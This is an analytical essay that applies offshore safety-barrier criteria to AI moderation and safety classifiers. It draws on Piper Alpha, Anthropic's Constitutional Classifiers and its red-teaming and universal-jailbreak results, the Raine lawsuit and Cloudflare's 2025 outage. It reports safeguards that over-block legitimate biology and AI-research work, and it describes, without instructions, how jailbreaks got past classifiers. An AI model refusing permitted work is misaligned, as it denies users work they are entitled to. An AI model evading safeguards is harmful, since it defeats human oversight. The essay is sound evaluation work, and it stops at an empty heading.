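# Applying offshore barrier criteria to moderation and safety classifiers: functionality, availability, reliability, survivability and independence

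## What an offshore performance standard contains

An offshore performance standard is a checkable statement of what a safety barrier on an oil or gas installation must achieve. Operators write one for each barrier they rely on to prevent a major accident, such as a fire or explosion that could kill several people, or to limit the harm if one happens. Engineers test the barrier against its standard for as long as the installation runs. The usual headings are functionality (what the barrier must do), availability (how much of the time it is ready), reliability (how likely it is to work when needed), survivability (whether it keeps working through the accident) and independence (whether one cause can disable several barriers together).

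A barrier is a measure that detects a dangerous situation, stops it developing or limits the harm. *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017), a memorandum from Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA), gives a typical example. Detectors pick up a gas leak, and their signal automatically cuts off sources of ignition in the area and shuts down production. An operator in the control room can then open relief valves that send the gas still in the pipework to the flare stack, a step called blowdown. PSA counts the operator and the operator's actions as elements of the barrier, along with the valves. A detector alone would not be enough, because detecting gas does not stop it burning.

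### From Piper Alpha to regulation 5

British law came to require performance standards because of Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform where explosions and fire killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. Vielvoye (1990), reporting on the public inquiry for the *Oil & Gas Journal*, writes that a leak of condensate, a light liquid hydrocarbon, led to a first explosion that knocked out the main power supply and the control room. The fire-water supply failed soon afterwards. The platform's operator had kept the diesel fire pumps in manual mode during diving work, despite a recommendation to change the practice. Even with the pumps running, scale would have blocked a substantial number of the deluge heads that spray the water. Government inspectors had visited the month before and missed several obvious deficiencies.

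Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, made 106 recommendations. He criticised the existing regulations for imposing solutions instead of setting objectives, and he wanted each operator to state its safety objectives, the system for reaching them, the performance standard to meet and the means of monitoring it. The government accepted all the recommendations. *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992) describes the resulting programme of goal-setting regulations. Barrell was then head of the new offshore division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

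That programme produced the 1995 fire and explosion regulations, known as PFEER. HSE's *Prevention of fire and explosion, and emergency response on offshore installations* (2016) contains the text and official commentary. Regulation 5 requires the duty holder, meaning the operator of a production installation or the owner of any other kind, to carry out an assessment by identifying the events that could lead to a major fire or explosion, or to an evacuation, and evaluating their likelihood and consequences. The duty holder must then establish "appropriate standards of performance" for anything provided to protect people from those events or get them away, and select the measures. It must record the assessment and repeat it as often as appropriate.

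The criteria come from HSE's guidance, as the regulation itself names none. In paragraph 57, HSE defines performance standards as qualitative or quantitative statements of the performance required of "a system, item of equipment, person or procedure". The duty holder uses these statements to manage a hazard throughout the life of the installation. Under paragraph 58, the duty holder decides what a standard contains, but it should include enough information for someone to judge the item's suitability and condition, and should cover functionality, reliability, availability and survivability where appropriate.

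Guidance of this kind is not compulsory, but HSE repeats the four properties in paragraph 71, which is part of an Approved Code of Practice and so carries more legal weight. A duty holder who is prosecuted and has not followed the code must show that it complied with the law in some other way. HSE also calls for "measurable and auditable" standards in that paragraph.

Under this arrangement, an operator could write an undemanding standard and then meet it, so the operator must defend the standard as well as the equipment. HSE's *The offshore installations (prevention of fire and explosion, emergency response) regulations 1995*, a note of advice to inspectors, says that the duty holder has to demonstrate in each case that the standard is appropriate and achievable, and that inspectors can examine all four properties.

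### The five criteria

NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore safety regulator, gives fuller definitions in its October 2025 guidance note, *Control measures and performance standards*. It recommends that a standard open with an aim. The aim of a gas detection system could be to detect gas, or to detect gas above its lower explosive limit, the lowest concentration at which it can ignite, and this choice determines what counts as a failure. The operator should also decide whether the standard applies to a single detector or to the whole system, in which several detectors may vote on whether there is a leak, though both may need a standard.

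Functionality is what the barrier must do to reduce risk as intended. For a firewater system, NOPSEMA would have the standard specify the quantity of water, the delivery rate per square metre and the time from the start of the fire to the first water on it. Capacity and speed are therefore part of the function, so a system that delivers the right amount of water too late has failed. In the note's second example, blowdown on a floating production vessel must bring the process system down to 6.5 barg (bar above atmospheric pressure) within 12 minutes. The control system can log pressure against time, so anyone can check afterwards whether the blowdown met its target. Blowdown can miss the target if shutdown valves leak or blowdown valves do not open on demand, and both kinds of valve have their own standards.

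Engineers typically design blowdown valves to "fail open", meaning that they open when they lose power or signal, which is the safe direction for these valves. The phrase has nearly the opposite connotation in software, because a filter that fails open lets traffic pass unchecked.

Availability is the share of time that a barrier is able to perform its function. NOPSEMA calculates it by adding operating time to standby time and dividing by the whole period, including time out of service. A firewater pump that is ready for 8,585 of the 8,760 hours in a year is 98% available. Standby time matters because most barriers are on standby nearly all the time. NOPSEMA also wants availability judged against how long the barrier is needed. For example, an emergency light's battery should last at least as long as people will need the light.

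A barrier's availability percentage depends heavily on how its function is defined. The diesel pumps on Piper Alpha were set to manual start during diving. They may well have been in working order at the time. If so, a log of mechanical condition would have shown them as available. But if their function was to start without anyone having to reach them, they were unavailable for the whole period of diving.

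NOPSEMA defines reliability as the probability that at any point in time the barrier will operate correctly for a further specified length of time. The usual measure is the mean time between failures. This suits machines that run continuously, but many barriers do not. A shutdown valve may stand still for months and then have to close once. The British industry's version of the criteria fits that case better. Richardson and Bowker's *Assurance and Verification Practitioner’s Guide* defines reliability as how likely the barrier is to perform on demand, where a demand is an event that calls on it to act. The corresponding measure is the probability of failure on demand. If a valve failed to close in 2 of 400 tests, the estimate would be 0.5%, regardless of how many hours the valve had been in service.

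Availability and reliability are easy to confuse, and NOPSEMA separates them with a short example: a maintenance crew gets better at repairing a recurrent failure, so that the downtime shrinks. Availability improves and reliability does not. Some invented numbers make the point exact. Write *m* for the average running time before a breakdown and *r* for the average repair time, so that

availability = *m* / (*m* + *r*).

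Suppose that a pump runs for 858.5 hours on average and then needs 17.5 hours of repair. Ten such cycles fill a year, and the pump is ready for 8,585 hours of it, which gives the 98% from before. If the crew halves the repair time to 8.75 hours, availability rises to 858.5 / 867.25, or about 99%. But the pump still breaks down after 858.5 hours of running. Assuming a constant failure rate, its chance of getting through a 24-hour fire without a breakdown is e^(−24/858.5), about 97.2%, and that figure is the same before and after the improvement. (Over a calendar year the pump will even break down slightly more often, because it spends more of the year running.)

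A standby pump can fail without anyone noticing, so NOPSEMA asks for function tests frequent enough to detect failures, and for prompt repair. If the crew tests a pump every 30 days and failures come at random, a fault stays hidden for 15 days on average, and during that time the records will list the pump as ready. Detecting a fault does little good unless it is repaired. By Cullen's account, the blocked deluge heads on Piper Alpha were a long-standing problem.

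Survivability is a barrier's ability to keep working during and after the accident it is meant to handle. It applies only to barriers that must work once an incident has begun, such as blowdown, emergency shutdown, fire protection and the means of escape. NOPSEMA's example is the temporary refuge, where people shelter while others assess the emergency and prepare an evacuation. The refuge must maintain its integrity for one hour. To help it do so in an uncontrolled gas release, its ventilation shuts down when detectors confirm gas in the air intakes, its doors have gas-tight seals, and its outside walls have fire protection in case the gas ignites. A survivability requirement therefore needs both a duration and a description of the event the barrier must withstand. On Piper Alpha, the first explosion knocked out the power and the control room, which the response to everything that followed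 depended on.

Barriers are independent when no shared cause would make them fail together. NOPSEMA gives the example of an oil storage tank on a floating production vessel, where a control system manages the level and a separate shutdown system acts if control fails. Both systems read the level through transmitters of the same type, so a defect in that type can leave both without a correct reading. NOPSEMA also describes two other shared causes, a technician who tests all the safety systems and calibrates every one wrongly, and a power supply that both systems use.

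If each of two barriers fails on 1 demand in 100, and the failures are unrelated, both fail together on 1 demand in 10,000. But if all the failures have the same cause, both fail together on 1 demand in 100, and the second barrier adds nothing. NOPSEMA concludes that it may not be appropriate to count barriers that share a cause of failure as separate. The Norwegian regulation *§ 5 Barriers*, published by Havtil (formerly the PSA), requires "sufficient independence" wherever more than one barrier is necessary. Under the guidance, a single fault or incident should not be able to impair several important barriers at once.

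### A list that varies

The five criteria are a convention, and regulators do not agree on the list. HSE lists four, omitting independence. NOPSEMA names independence on its opening page, along with compatibility, maintainability, benefit and cost, but its list of what a performance standard contains has "dependency" instead and keeps compatibility as a sixth heading. Compatibility is whether a new measure works with the facility and the measures already there. NOPSEMA's example is an installation that ends up with two cable colour schemes in one electrical system after a revision of the wiring standard.

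NOPSEMA defines dependency as the degree to which a barrier relies on other systems to work. A barrier can depend on another system and still be independent of the other barriers. For example, a fire pump depends entirely on its own diesel tank, but a failure of that tank would not disable the gas detectors. A dependency undermines a set of barriers when they share it.

British industry uses a different fifth heading. Richardson and Bowker give the list as FARSI, with a final I for "interaction", and the Energy Institute's *Guidelines for management of safety critical elements (SCEs)* (2020) uses "interactions and dependencies". Interaction is broader than independence because it also covers barriers that interfere with each other, even if they share no cause of failure. Under HSE's code of practice, duty holders should identify cases in which the action of one safety system may inhibit another.

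The Norwegian grouping differs more. PSA lists three properties: functionality, the effect of a barrier on the chain of events; integrity, its ability to be in place and intact at all times; and robustness. Integrity roughly covers availability and reliability. Robustness includes both surviving the accident and withstanding situations "somewhat different from the intended circumstances". NOPSEMA has no separate heading for the second ability, although it tells operators to consider the full range of operating circumstances. That ability may be the most important property for a learned model, which constantly receives inputs unlike its training examples. *Annex K* (Hostrup, 2026), a set of slides on barrier management from the oil company Equinor, uses another arrangement, taken from the Norwegian standard NORSOK S-001. Its headings are role, interfaces, required utilities, functional requirements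 and survivability, so availability and reliability have no heading of their own.

Much of this variation is in how the criteria are grouped and labelled, but it is still a reason not to treat the five as a complete theory of what makes a barrier good. They are headings that engineers have found useful for physical equipment, mostly equipment that protects against fire, explosion and loss of containment.

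A barrier with a written standard can still fail. HSE reviewed how the industry managed its safety equipment between 2004 and 2007 and concluded that verification, the check by an independent and competent person, was not delivering the expected benefits. Richardson and Bowker, consultants who drafted performance standards for operators, found some standards from the design stage still in use, unaltered, years into operation. Design and operational standards have different purposes. A design standard specifies the flow and pressure that a fire pump must deliver, while an operational standard sets out how the operator will keep confirming that the pump delivers them. Richardson and Bowker recommend listing the requirement for each function side by side with the routine test that gives assurance it is met and the independent check.

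*Safety critical elements good repair and condition*, another HSE note to inspectors, describes a related fault in maintenance records. It says that maintenance routines often omit the right questions about the condition or availability of equipment, or that staff don't record the answers properly. The records inspectors should look for include downtime and repair time where these are needed to demonstrate availability, since a claim of 98% availability has little support without them.

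### When the barrier is a classifier

Offshore performance standards can cover software and procedures as well as equipment such as pumps and valves. The British definition of a safety-critical element, which Richardson and Bowker quote, expressly includes computer programs. NOPSEMA applies the same criteria to procedures, including the permit-to-work system, the paperwork that authorises hazardous jobs and keeps them from conflicting. For that system, reliability means whether the workforce complies with it, which the operator measures by audit. NOPSEMA also accepts that some criteria may not be relevant to a procedure. There is therefore precedent for both redefining a criterion and leaving one out.

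A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes. A learned classifier is trained to do this from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Companies use learned classifiers to screen posts, images and videos on social platforms, as well as what people type into AI systems and what those systems produce in reply.

A classifier used as a barrier has four parts: a model, a score, a threshold and an action. The model alone is not a barrier, just as a gas detector connected to nothing is not. The model takes in an item, such as a message, and produces a score, commonly between 0 and 1, that represents how likely the item is to be harmful. The threshold turns the score into a decision. With a threshold of 0.8, a message that scores 0.83 counts as harmful and one that scores 0.79 does not. The system then acts on the decision. It may block the message, remove a post, stop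 an AI model's answer partway or send the item to a human reviewer.

Such a barrier has two error rates. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless items that it stops. The counts below are invented and describe a day when 10,000 messages arrive, 100 of them harmful.

| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
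| Harmful messages | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| All messages | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The classifier misses 10 of the 100 harmful messages, a miss rate of 10%, and stops 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, a false-block rate of 1%. More than half of the messages it stops (99 of 189) are still harmless, because harmless messages are so much more common.

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. For example, it might cut misses from 10 to 4 (a 4% miss rate) and raise false blocks from 99 to 396 (a 4% false-block rate). A standard that limited only the miss rate would be worthless, because a classifier that blocks everything would meet it with a miss rate of zero. A usable standard has to state both rates for the same threshold.

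The miss rate is also much harder to measure than whether a valve closes. The harmful messages in the table are already known, but in operation nobody would know about the 10 misses unless a person or a more accurate tool checked the messages that got through. A random sample of 1,000 of those 9,811 messages would contain about one miss.

Gas detection is a fairly close analogy for a classifier. The detector corresponds to the model, the measured concentration to the score, the alarm setting to the threshold and the shutdown to the action. The analogy is weaker in a few places. Chemistry determines the lower explosive limit of a gas, but people have to decide what counts as harmful and may disagree about it. People may also reword harmful requests to get past the classifier, a problem that gas leaks do not present but that designers of cybersecurity barriers have long faced.

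A deeper difference is what counts as failure. The pump with a mean time between failures of 858.5 hours works until it breaks, and then a crew repairs it. The classifier in the table misses one harmful message in ten even when nothing needs repair. It is unclear whether those misses belong under reliability, as failures on demand, or under functionality, as a limit on what the barrier can do. It is also unclear what a classifier would have to survive and when two classifiers count as independent. This leaves open which of the five criteria keep their offshore meaning when the barrier is a learned classifier, which need a new definition, and which have no clear counterpart.

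## Functionality: what Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are required to do

Functionality should be the easiest criterion to apply to a classifier, since every barrier has a function. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has published enough about its Constitutional Classifiers to try applying it in detail. These classifiers are meant to stop people from using a chatbot to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their main target is the universal jailbreak, a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards on most questions in a domain. Someone without expertise could use one to get reliable help with each step of a long technical process.

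### From a written list to a stopped answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers based on a constitution, a document that lists in ordinary language the kinds of content to block and the kinds to allow. The version for chemical weapons lists purifying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless. The harmless list is essential because it keeps the classifiers from refusing too much.

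Anthropic then uses the constitution to generate training data. A language model with no safety training writes questions that span the listed categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic translates and paraphrases these examples for variety, and uses another model to generate attempts at evasion. It then trains existing language models on this data, mixed with a large pool of harmless material. If the categories change, Anthropic can generate new data and retrain.

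The system has two classifiers. The input classifier scores the user's prompt. The output classifier scores the answer while the model is still producing it, which is harder. Language models write in tokens (words or pieces of words), and a chatbot usually shows each one as it appears. After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. Write *s*ₜ for the score after *t* tokens and *θ* for the threshold. The system stops the answer at the first *t* for which

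*s*ₜ > *θ*.

An answer therefore gets through only if its score never exceeds the threshold. A long answer, even a harmless one, has more chances to cross it than a short one. The system also can't take back what the user has already read.

The barrier has to detect, decide and act, and it can fail at any of these steps. During testing, Anthropic found a failure at the last step. One tester appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was an error in the surrounding software, which let up to 128 more tokens (very roughly 100 words) reach the user after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Measuring the classifier's accuracy alone would not have revealed this error.

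For a later version, the researchers tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts within fixed limits on false blocks. On WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the classifiers could raise the false-block rate by at most 0.5 percentage points for multi-turn conversations, and the rate for single-turn queries could not exceed 5%. This procedure limits the false-block rate in advance but not the miss rate. Offshore standards more or less reverse this by starting with the required reliability, which NOPSEMA wants to reflect how likely and how severe the accident is. If a standard limited both rates, a classifier would have to meet both limits at once or be rejected.

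### What the tests measured

Sharma and colleagues tested two quite different systems, and it is easy to run their results together.

The first was a prototype covering all four kinds of weapon. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it (red-teaming) and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 submissions got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the company could not have deployed it.

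The second system used smaller classifiers and a constitution for chemical weapons only. On automated jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of training, the guarded model blocked more than 95%, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. They added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. This system is much more practical than the prototype, but the thousands of hours of human attacks were spent on the prototype. With the broader weapons constitution, the improved method had a false-block rate of about 1.74%.

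The 95% also describes the whole guarded system, including the model's own refusals. Of every 100 attempts, 86 would have succeeded against the model alone and fewer than 5 succeeded with the classifiers in place, so the classifiers stopped at least 81 of the 86, or 94%. The two percentages are close here, but they could be far apart for a model that refused most attempts by itself, because the whole system could then score well even with a poor classifier. Offshore operators must also decide whether a standard covers one gas detector or the whole detection system.

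*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changed the design. Its "exchange classifier" scores an answer together with the prompt that produced it, because some answers look harmless in isolation. The paper then adds a first stage that uses less compute, screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage. In the final version, the first stage reads the guarded model's internal state, which takes almost no extra compute.

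The researchers counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got more than five of eight target questions answered with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
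| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in cost. If the last generation added about a quarter to the cost of running the model, as the 2025 classifiers did, the final version would add less than 1%. (This is only a rough conversion, since the classifiers are not identical.)

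Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% they give for the previous generation. They compare it with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the improvement look larger. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. All of these rates count every refusal, including correct ones, so they are better read as upper limits on false blocks as a share of traffic than as false-block rates.

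The evidence for greater robustness is encouraging but limited. The final version withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, and its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. At the previous generation's rate of discovery, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but if discoveries came at random, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The guarded model, the questions and the bounty rules also changed between rounds. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version either, but experts working outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of this work, acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

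### The same barrier as an offshore requirement

Most of this fits the form of an offshore functional requirement. The table sets a firewater system beside a classifier barrier for chemical weapons.

| Part of the requirement | Firewater system | Classifier barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard covered | Fire in a named area | Chemical-weapons content, as defined in a dated version of the constitution |
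| Action | Spray water over the area | Refuse the prompt or stop the answer |
| Response time | Time from the start of the fire to the first water | Harmful tokens shown to the user before the stop |
| Capacity | Quantity of water and delivery rate per square metre | Exchanges scored per second at peak traffic, with none skipped |
| Operating limits | Range of pressure and temperature | Languages, input length and media types covered |
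| Permitted errors | Usually implicit in the rest | Maximum miss rate and maximum false-block rate at one threshold |

Response time carries over well to classifiers, provided that it is measured from the start of the hazard. NOPSEMA counts from the start of the fire, not from the alarm, so slow detection uses up some of the allowed time. For a classifier, the count should begin with the first harmful token. Tokens are a better unit than seconds because what matters is how much the user has read. With a limit of 20 tokens, for example, the system with the 128-token error would have failed even if the classifier had flagged every answer instantly.

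Blocking quickly conflicts somewhat with avoiding false blocks. Cunningham and colleagues train their first stage on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't stop a harmless answer, and they use a similar running average in operation. When an answer is harmful, the averaging presumably delays the block by a few tokens. A written limit on response time would determine how much averaging is acceptable.

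Capacity depends mostly on computing power, but in a two-stage design it also depends on the share of exchanges that the first stage sends to the second. In a month-long trial on live traffic, that share was about 5.5%. If an operator sized the second stage for exactly 5.5% and a wave of attacks raised the share to 20%, the second stage would need nearly four times the capacity. Without it, exchanges would have to wait, go unchecked or be refused. The requirement should therefore specify the highest share that the second stage can handle, as well as the total traffic.

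Operating limits are harder to define. NOPSEMA suggests that operators set upper and lower performance limits for some barriers, keep the normal operating range safely inside them, and investigate whenever a barrier goes outside them. A classifier's operator could set such a limit on conversation length. In one analysis, Cunningham and colleagues cut the test conversations off at 20,000 tokens, so its results apply up to that length. An operator relying on those results could make 20,000 tokens the rated limit, log every longer conversation, and decide beforehand whether to refuse it, send it to a stronger check or let it continue.

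A classifier that performs well in English and Spanish may do badly in Welsh. An operator can be warned when pressure goes outside set limits, but languages have no such scale. Sharma and colleagues include translated examples in training, which should help, but a requirement would still have to list the languages in which someone has measured the classifier's performance. The same applies to images and audio. Miss rates can differ a great deal between kinds of input, so an overall average is not enough.

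### A definition that people dispute and revise

NOPSEMA also asks for standards that are "not open to wide interpretation". A standard set in litres per minute easily meets this requirement, but one that refers to "harmful chemical information" does not. A constitution narrows the term, but its categories still need interpreting. For example, a question about purifying a solvent could come from a student or from someone making a weapon.

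Testers also have to decide how much harmful information makes an answer a failure. In the 2025 red-teaming, nine submissions got answers to more than six of the ten questions when an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded one to count. When the same submissions were graded against the full detail, none got answers to more than five. The automated tests used a third rule, which counted an answer as a failure if it covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unguarded one. Each of these rules is defensible, but a miss rate means little unless the standard specifies which one to use.

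The definition also changes after deployment. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for biology and cybersecurity, among other areas. When one of them fires, the system usually passes the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, which Anthropic calls a fallback. At launch, this happened to almost all biology queries, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Unlike the 2025 procedure, this approach put the concern about misses first.

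A later adjustment cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. A more accurate classifier or a narrower definition of what to block could explain this reduction, and the percentage alone doesn't show which. In cybersecurity, the policy itself changed. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the document that describes the model's capabilities and safeguards), the newer model will allow people to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but Anthropic otherwise aims to block the same risky exchanges as with Fable 5. A block that was correct under the old policy can become a false block under the new one, even if the classifier hasn't changed. Error rates from before and after such a revision are not comparable unless someone relabels the test set.

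Some of the disagreement is about whether a category belongs on the list at all. Fable 5 also had safeguards against its use in developing frontier (the most advanced) language models, which is ordinary work for many AI researchers. Anthropic defended the restriction, which it had at first applied without making it visible to users. It later apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguards visible (Fortune, 2026). Visibility matters for functionality because users who don't know that a classifier has acted cannot report false blocks, so the operator loses one of its few ways of finding them. The requirement should therefore include what users are told when the classifier acts.

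### Gas detectors have false alarms too

An offshore engineer could reasonably reply that none of this is new. Engineers have to choose the concentration at which a gas alarm sounds. Too low a setting lets harmless traces of gas shut down production, and too high a setting delays the warning. They make several detectors vote partly to prevent a single faulty reading from causing a shutdown. Even with these trade-offs, they have written usable requirements for gas detection.

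The reply is right that choosing a threshold is a judgement for both gas detectors and classifiers, and the need to balance two kinds of error does not rule out a functional requirement for a classifier. But the reply does not solve the problem with definitions. A technician can test a gas detector with a cylinder of known concentration, and another laboratory can check the cylinder. The equivalent for a classifier is a set of examples labelled by people or models applying the disputed definition. Two careful laboratories could label the same example differently without either making a measurement error.

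False blocks are also much more numerous than false gas alarms. A crew can investigate a false alarm, but a classifier makes a decision about every exchange, so even a very low refusal rate produces a steady stream of blocks. On a hypothetical service with 10 million exchanges a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 5,000 refusals a day. If four-fifths of those were mistaken, the classifier would block 4,000 legitimate requests a day while working as designed.

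These failures are not spread evenly. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false positives was more noticeable on chemistry-related questions. The imbalance was more extreme at the launch of Fable 5. More than 95% of sessions ran without any fallback, according to early Anthropic data quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, but almost no biology question reached the model at the time. A barrier could meet a limit on the average false-block rate and still be useless to biologists, so the requirement would need a separate limit for the people who work closest to the hazard.

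### Detection without action

A lawsuit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, concerns what happens after moderation software flags a message. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued the company that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image he sent. They also allege that it flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%, but that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

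OpenAI denies responsibility for the teenager's death by suicide. It said in a court filing that the death was "not caused by ChatGPT" and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company also argued he had violated the terms of use and deliberately worked around the safety measures. The family's lawyer rejects this account and accuses OpenAI of releasing the model despite concerns about it.

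Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge grouped the case with other lawsuits, 13 in all, at the end of January 2026. In August another judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Both steps were procedural, and the family's claims remain allegations.

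If the allegations are accurate, they describe more than one kind of failure. The family also alleges that the software gave the last image he uploaded a self-harm score of 0%, which would be a detection failure that a better model might have prevented. But the software had already detected the 377 flagged messages. A more accurate classifier would have produced better flags, but they still would not have been connected to any mechanism for stopping the conversation.

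The family alleges that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. A decision rule that considered each message separately would treat the twentieth flag in a week like the first. A functional requirement for this hazard would have to specify whether the barrier evaluates single messages or whole conversations, and how many flags, over what period, call for a stronger response.

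The requirement would also have to name the response, which is less obvious than closing a valve. Cutting off a conversation might leave someone in crisis with nobody to talk to. Other possibilities are to show a helpline number, bring in a trained person or contact the authorities. At the time of the lawsuit, OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm conversations to law enforcement (Axios, *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide*, 2025). According to OpenAI, ChatGPT directed the teenager to help more than 100 times. That would meet a requirement to direct users to help, but not one to end the conversation or alert a person.

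## Availability: the Cloudflare bot-scoring failure of November 2025

An offshore barrier is available only when it can perform its function. Software companies usually measure availability as uptime, which they promise in contracts and which normally means that a service responds without an error. An outage on 18 November 2025 at Cloudflare, whose servers sit between many websites and their visitors, showed the difference.

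Cloudflare uses a machine-learned model to give every request that crosses its network a bot score, an estimate of whether a person or a program sent it. Websites set rules that block or admit visitors based on the score. Together, the model, the score and the rules form a classifier barrier, although the harm they prevent is less severe than the harm from a chemical weapon.

### From a permission change to error pages

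Cloudflare (2025) published an account of the failure the same day. The bot-scoring model makes its predictions from a list of features, which are traits of a request. Because bot operators change their tactics quickly, a database query rebuilt this list every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent the resulting file to every machine on its network.

At 11:05 (all times are UTC), engineers changed the permissions on the database so that users could see details of some underlying tables. The query did not specify which database it wanted, so it began to return duplicate features. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software that read the file had a hard limit of 200. The file with the duplicates exceeded it. (Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size, but the number of features must have more than tripled to pass the limit.)

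The effect depended on which version of Cloudflare's proxy, the software that routes traffic, a website was using. The newer version could not handle the error and crashed, so visitors saw error pages. The older version produced no errors but gave every request a score of zero, which websites' rules treated as a sign of a bot. Websites on the older version that blocked bots therefore turned away large numbers of human visitors, while those that didn't use the scores were unaffected. Nobody had chosen these outcomes, which followed from how each version happened to handle a bad file.

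An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but the engineers at first suspected an attack. Only part of the database cluster had the new permissions, so the query sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on outside infrastructure, also went down by coincidence. ThousandEyes (2025), a network monitoring service, found from outside that the errors occurred when the bot feature tried to evaluate a request.

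At 13:05 the engineers reduced the damage by routing two services around the newer proxy. By 13:37 they were working to restore an earlier version of the file. They stopped producing new files at 14:24, and by 14:30 a good file had reached the whole network and most traffic was flowing. The last services recovered at 17:06.

Cloudflare's timeline lists the first errors at 11:28. If the outage ended at 14:30, it lasted 182 minutes, and availability for November was 99.58%. If it ended at 17:06, it lasted 338 minutes, and availability was 99.22%. In December, Cloudflare said the failure lasted about two hours and ten minutes, which would give 99.70%. A standard therefore has to define when an outage starts and ends. Even then, counting only errors would miss the failure of the older proxy, which kept responding throughout but returned useless scores.

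### Open, closed or stale

Cloudflare published its recovery plan, *Code Orange* (2025), after a second outage on 5 December affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. The plan identified two points at which better design could have contained the November failure. Software that read a bad file should have fallen back on checked default values. If the bot module still failed, the proxy should have let the traffic through with a "passable classification". Cloudflare also committed to releasing configuration changes in stages, as it already did with software, so that automatic checks could reverse a bad change before it spread.

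Cloudflare (2026) reported in May that this work was complete. Its systems now "fail stale" where possible and keep using the last configuration that worked. Where that is impossible, Cloudflare has decided case by case whether a component should fail open or fail closed. The bot classifier fails open, because the company considers this much better for its customers than downtime.

Failing stale suits a classifier well, since yesterday's version will usually catch most of what today's would. But a stale version gets worse with age, and there is no crash to alert operators. In November, Cloudflare called fast and frequent updates to the feature file critical, but by December it judged that near-instant changes were rarely necessary. A performance standard could set a maximum age for the model and its data, after which the barrier counts as unavailable.

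Offshore engineers can usually design a valve to fail in a safe position, open for a blowdown valve and closed for a shutdown valve. An unnecessary shutdown interrupts production, but it makes everyone on board safer by leaving less fuel under less pressure. Some offshore barriers have no safe position to fail in, such as a fire pump, which stops when it loses power.

An operator can set a classifier to fail open or closed, but neither is safe for everyone, because refusing a request can hurt someone too. If a chemical-weapons classifier fails closed, students have to wait for help with chemistry, which most people would probably accept. If a self-harm classifier fails closed, someone in crisis may get an error message. Cloudflare's customers have conflicting interests as well. A newspaper may prefer to admit a few bots for an afternoon, but a ticket seller under attack from resale bots might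 rather block all traffic.

The November outage also locked out website owners who needed to respond to it. Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, protected the login page they use to manage their settings. When Turnstile failed, most owners who were not already logged in could not get in.

People may also bypass a barrier that fails closed. Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for firms to ask after the outage, including who had approved emergency routing changes and whether these had become permanent. A firm that routed its traffic around Cloudflare to get back online would have lost Cloudflare's protection, possibly until long after the outage ended.

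### An unfiltered answer counts as uptime

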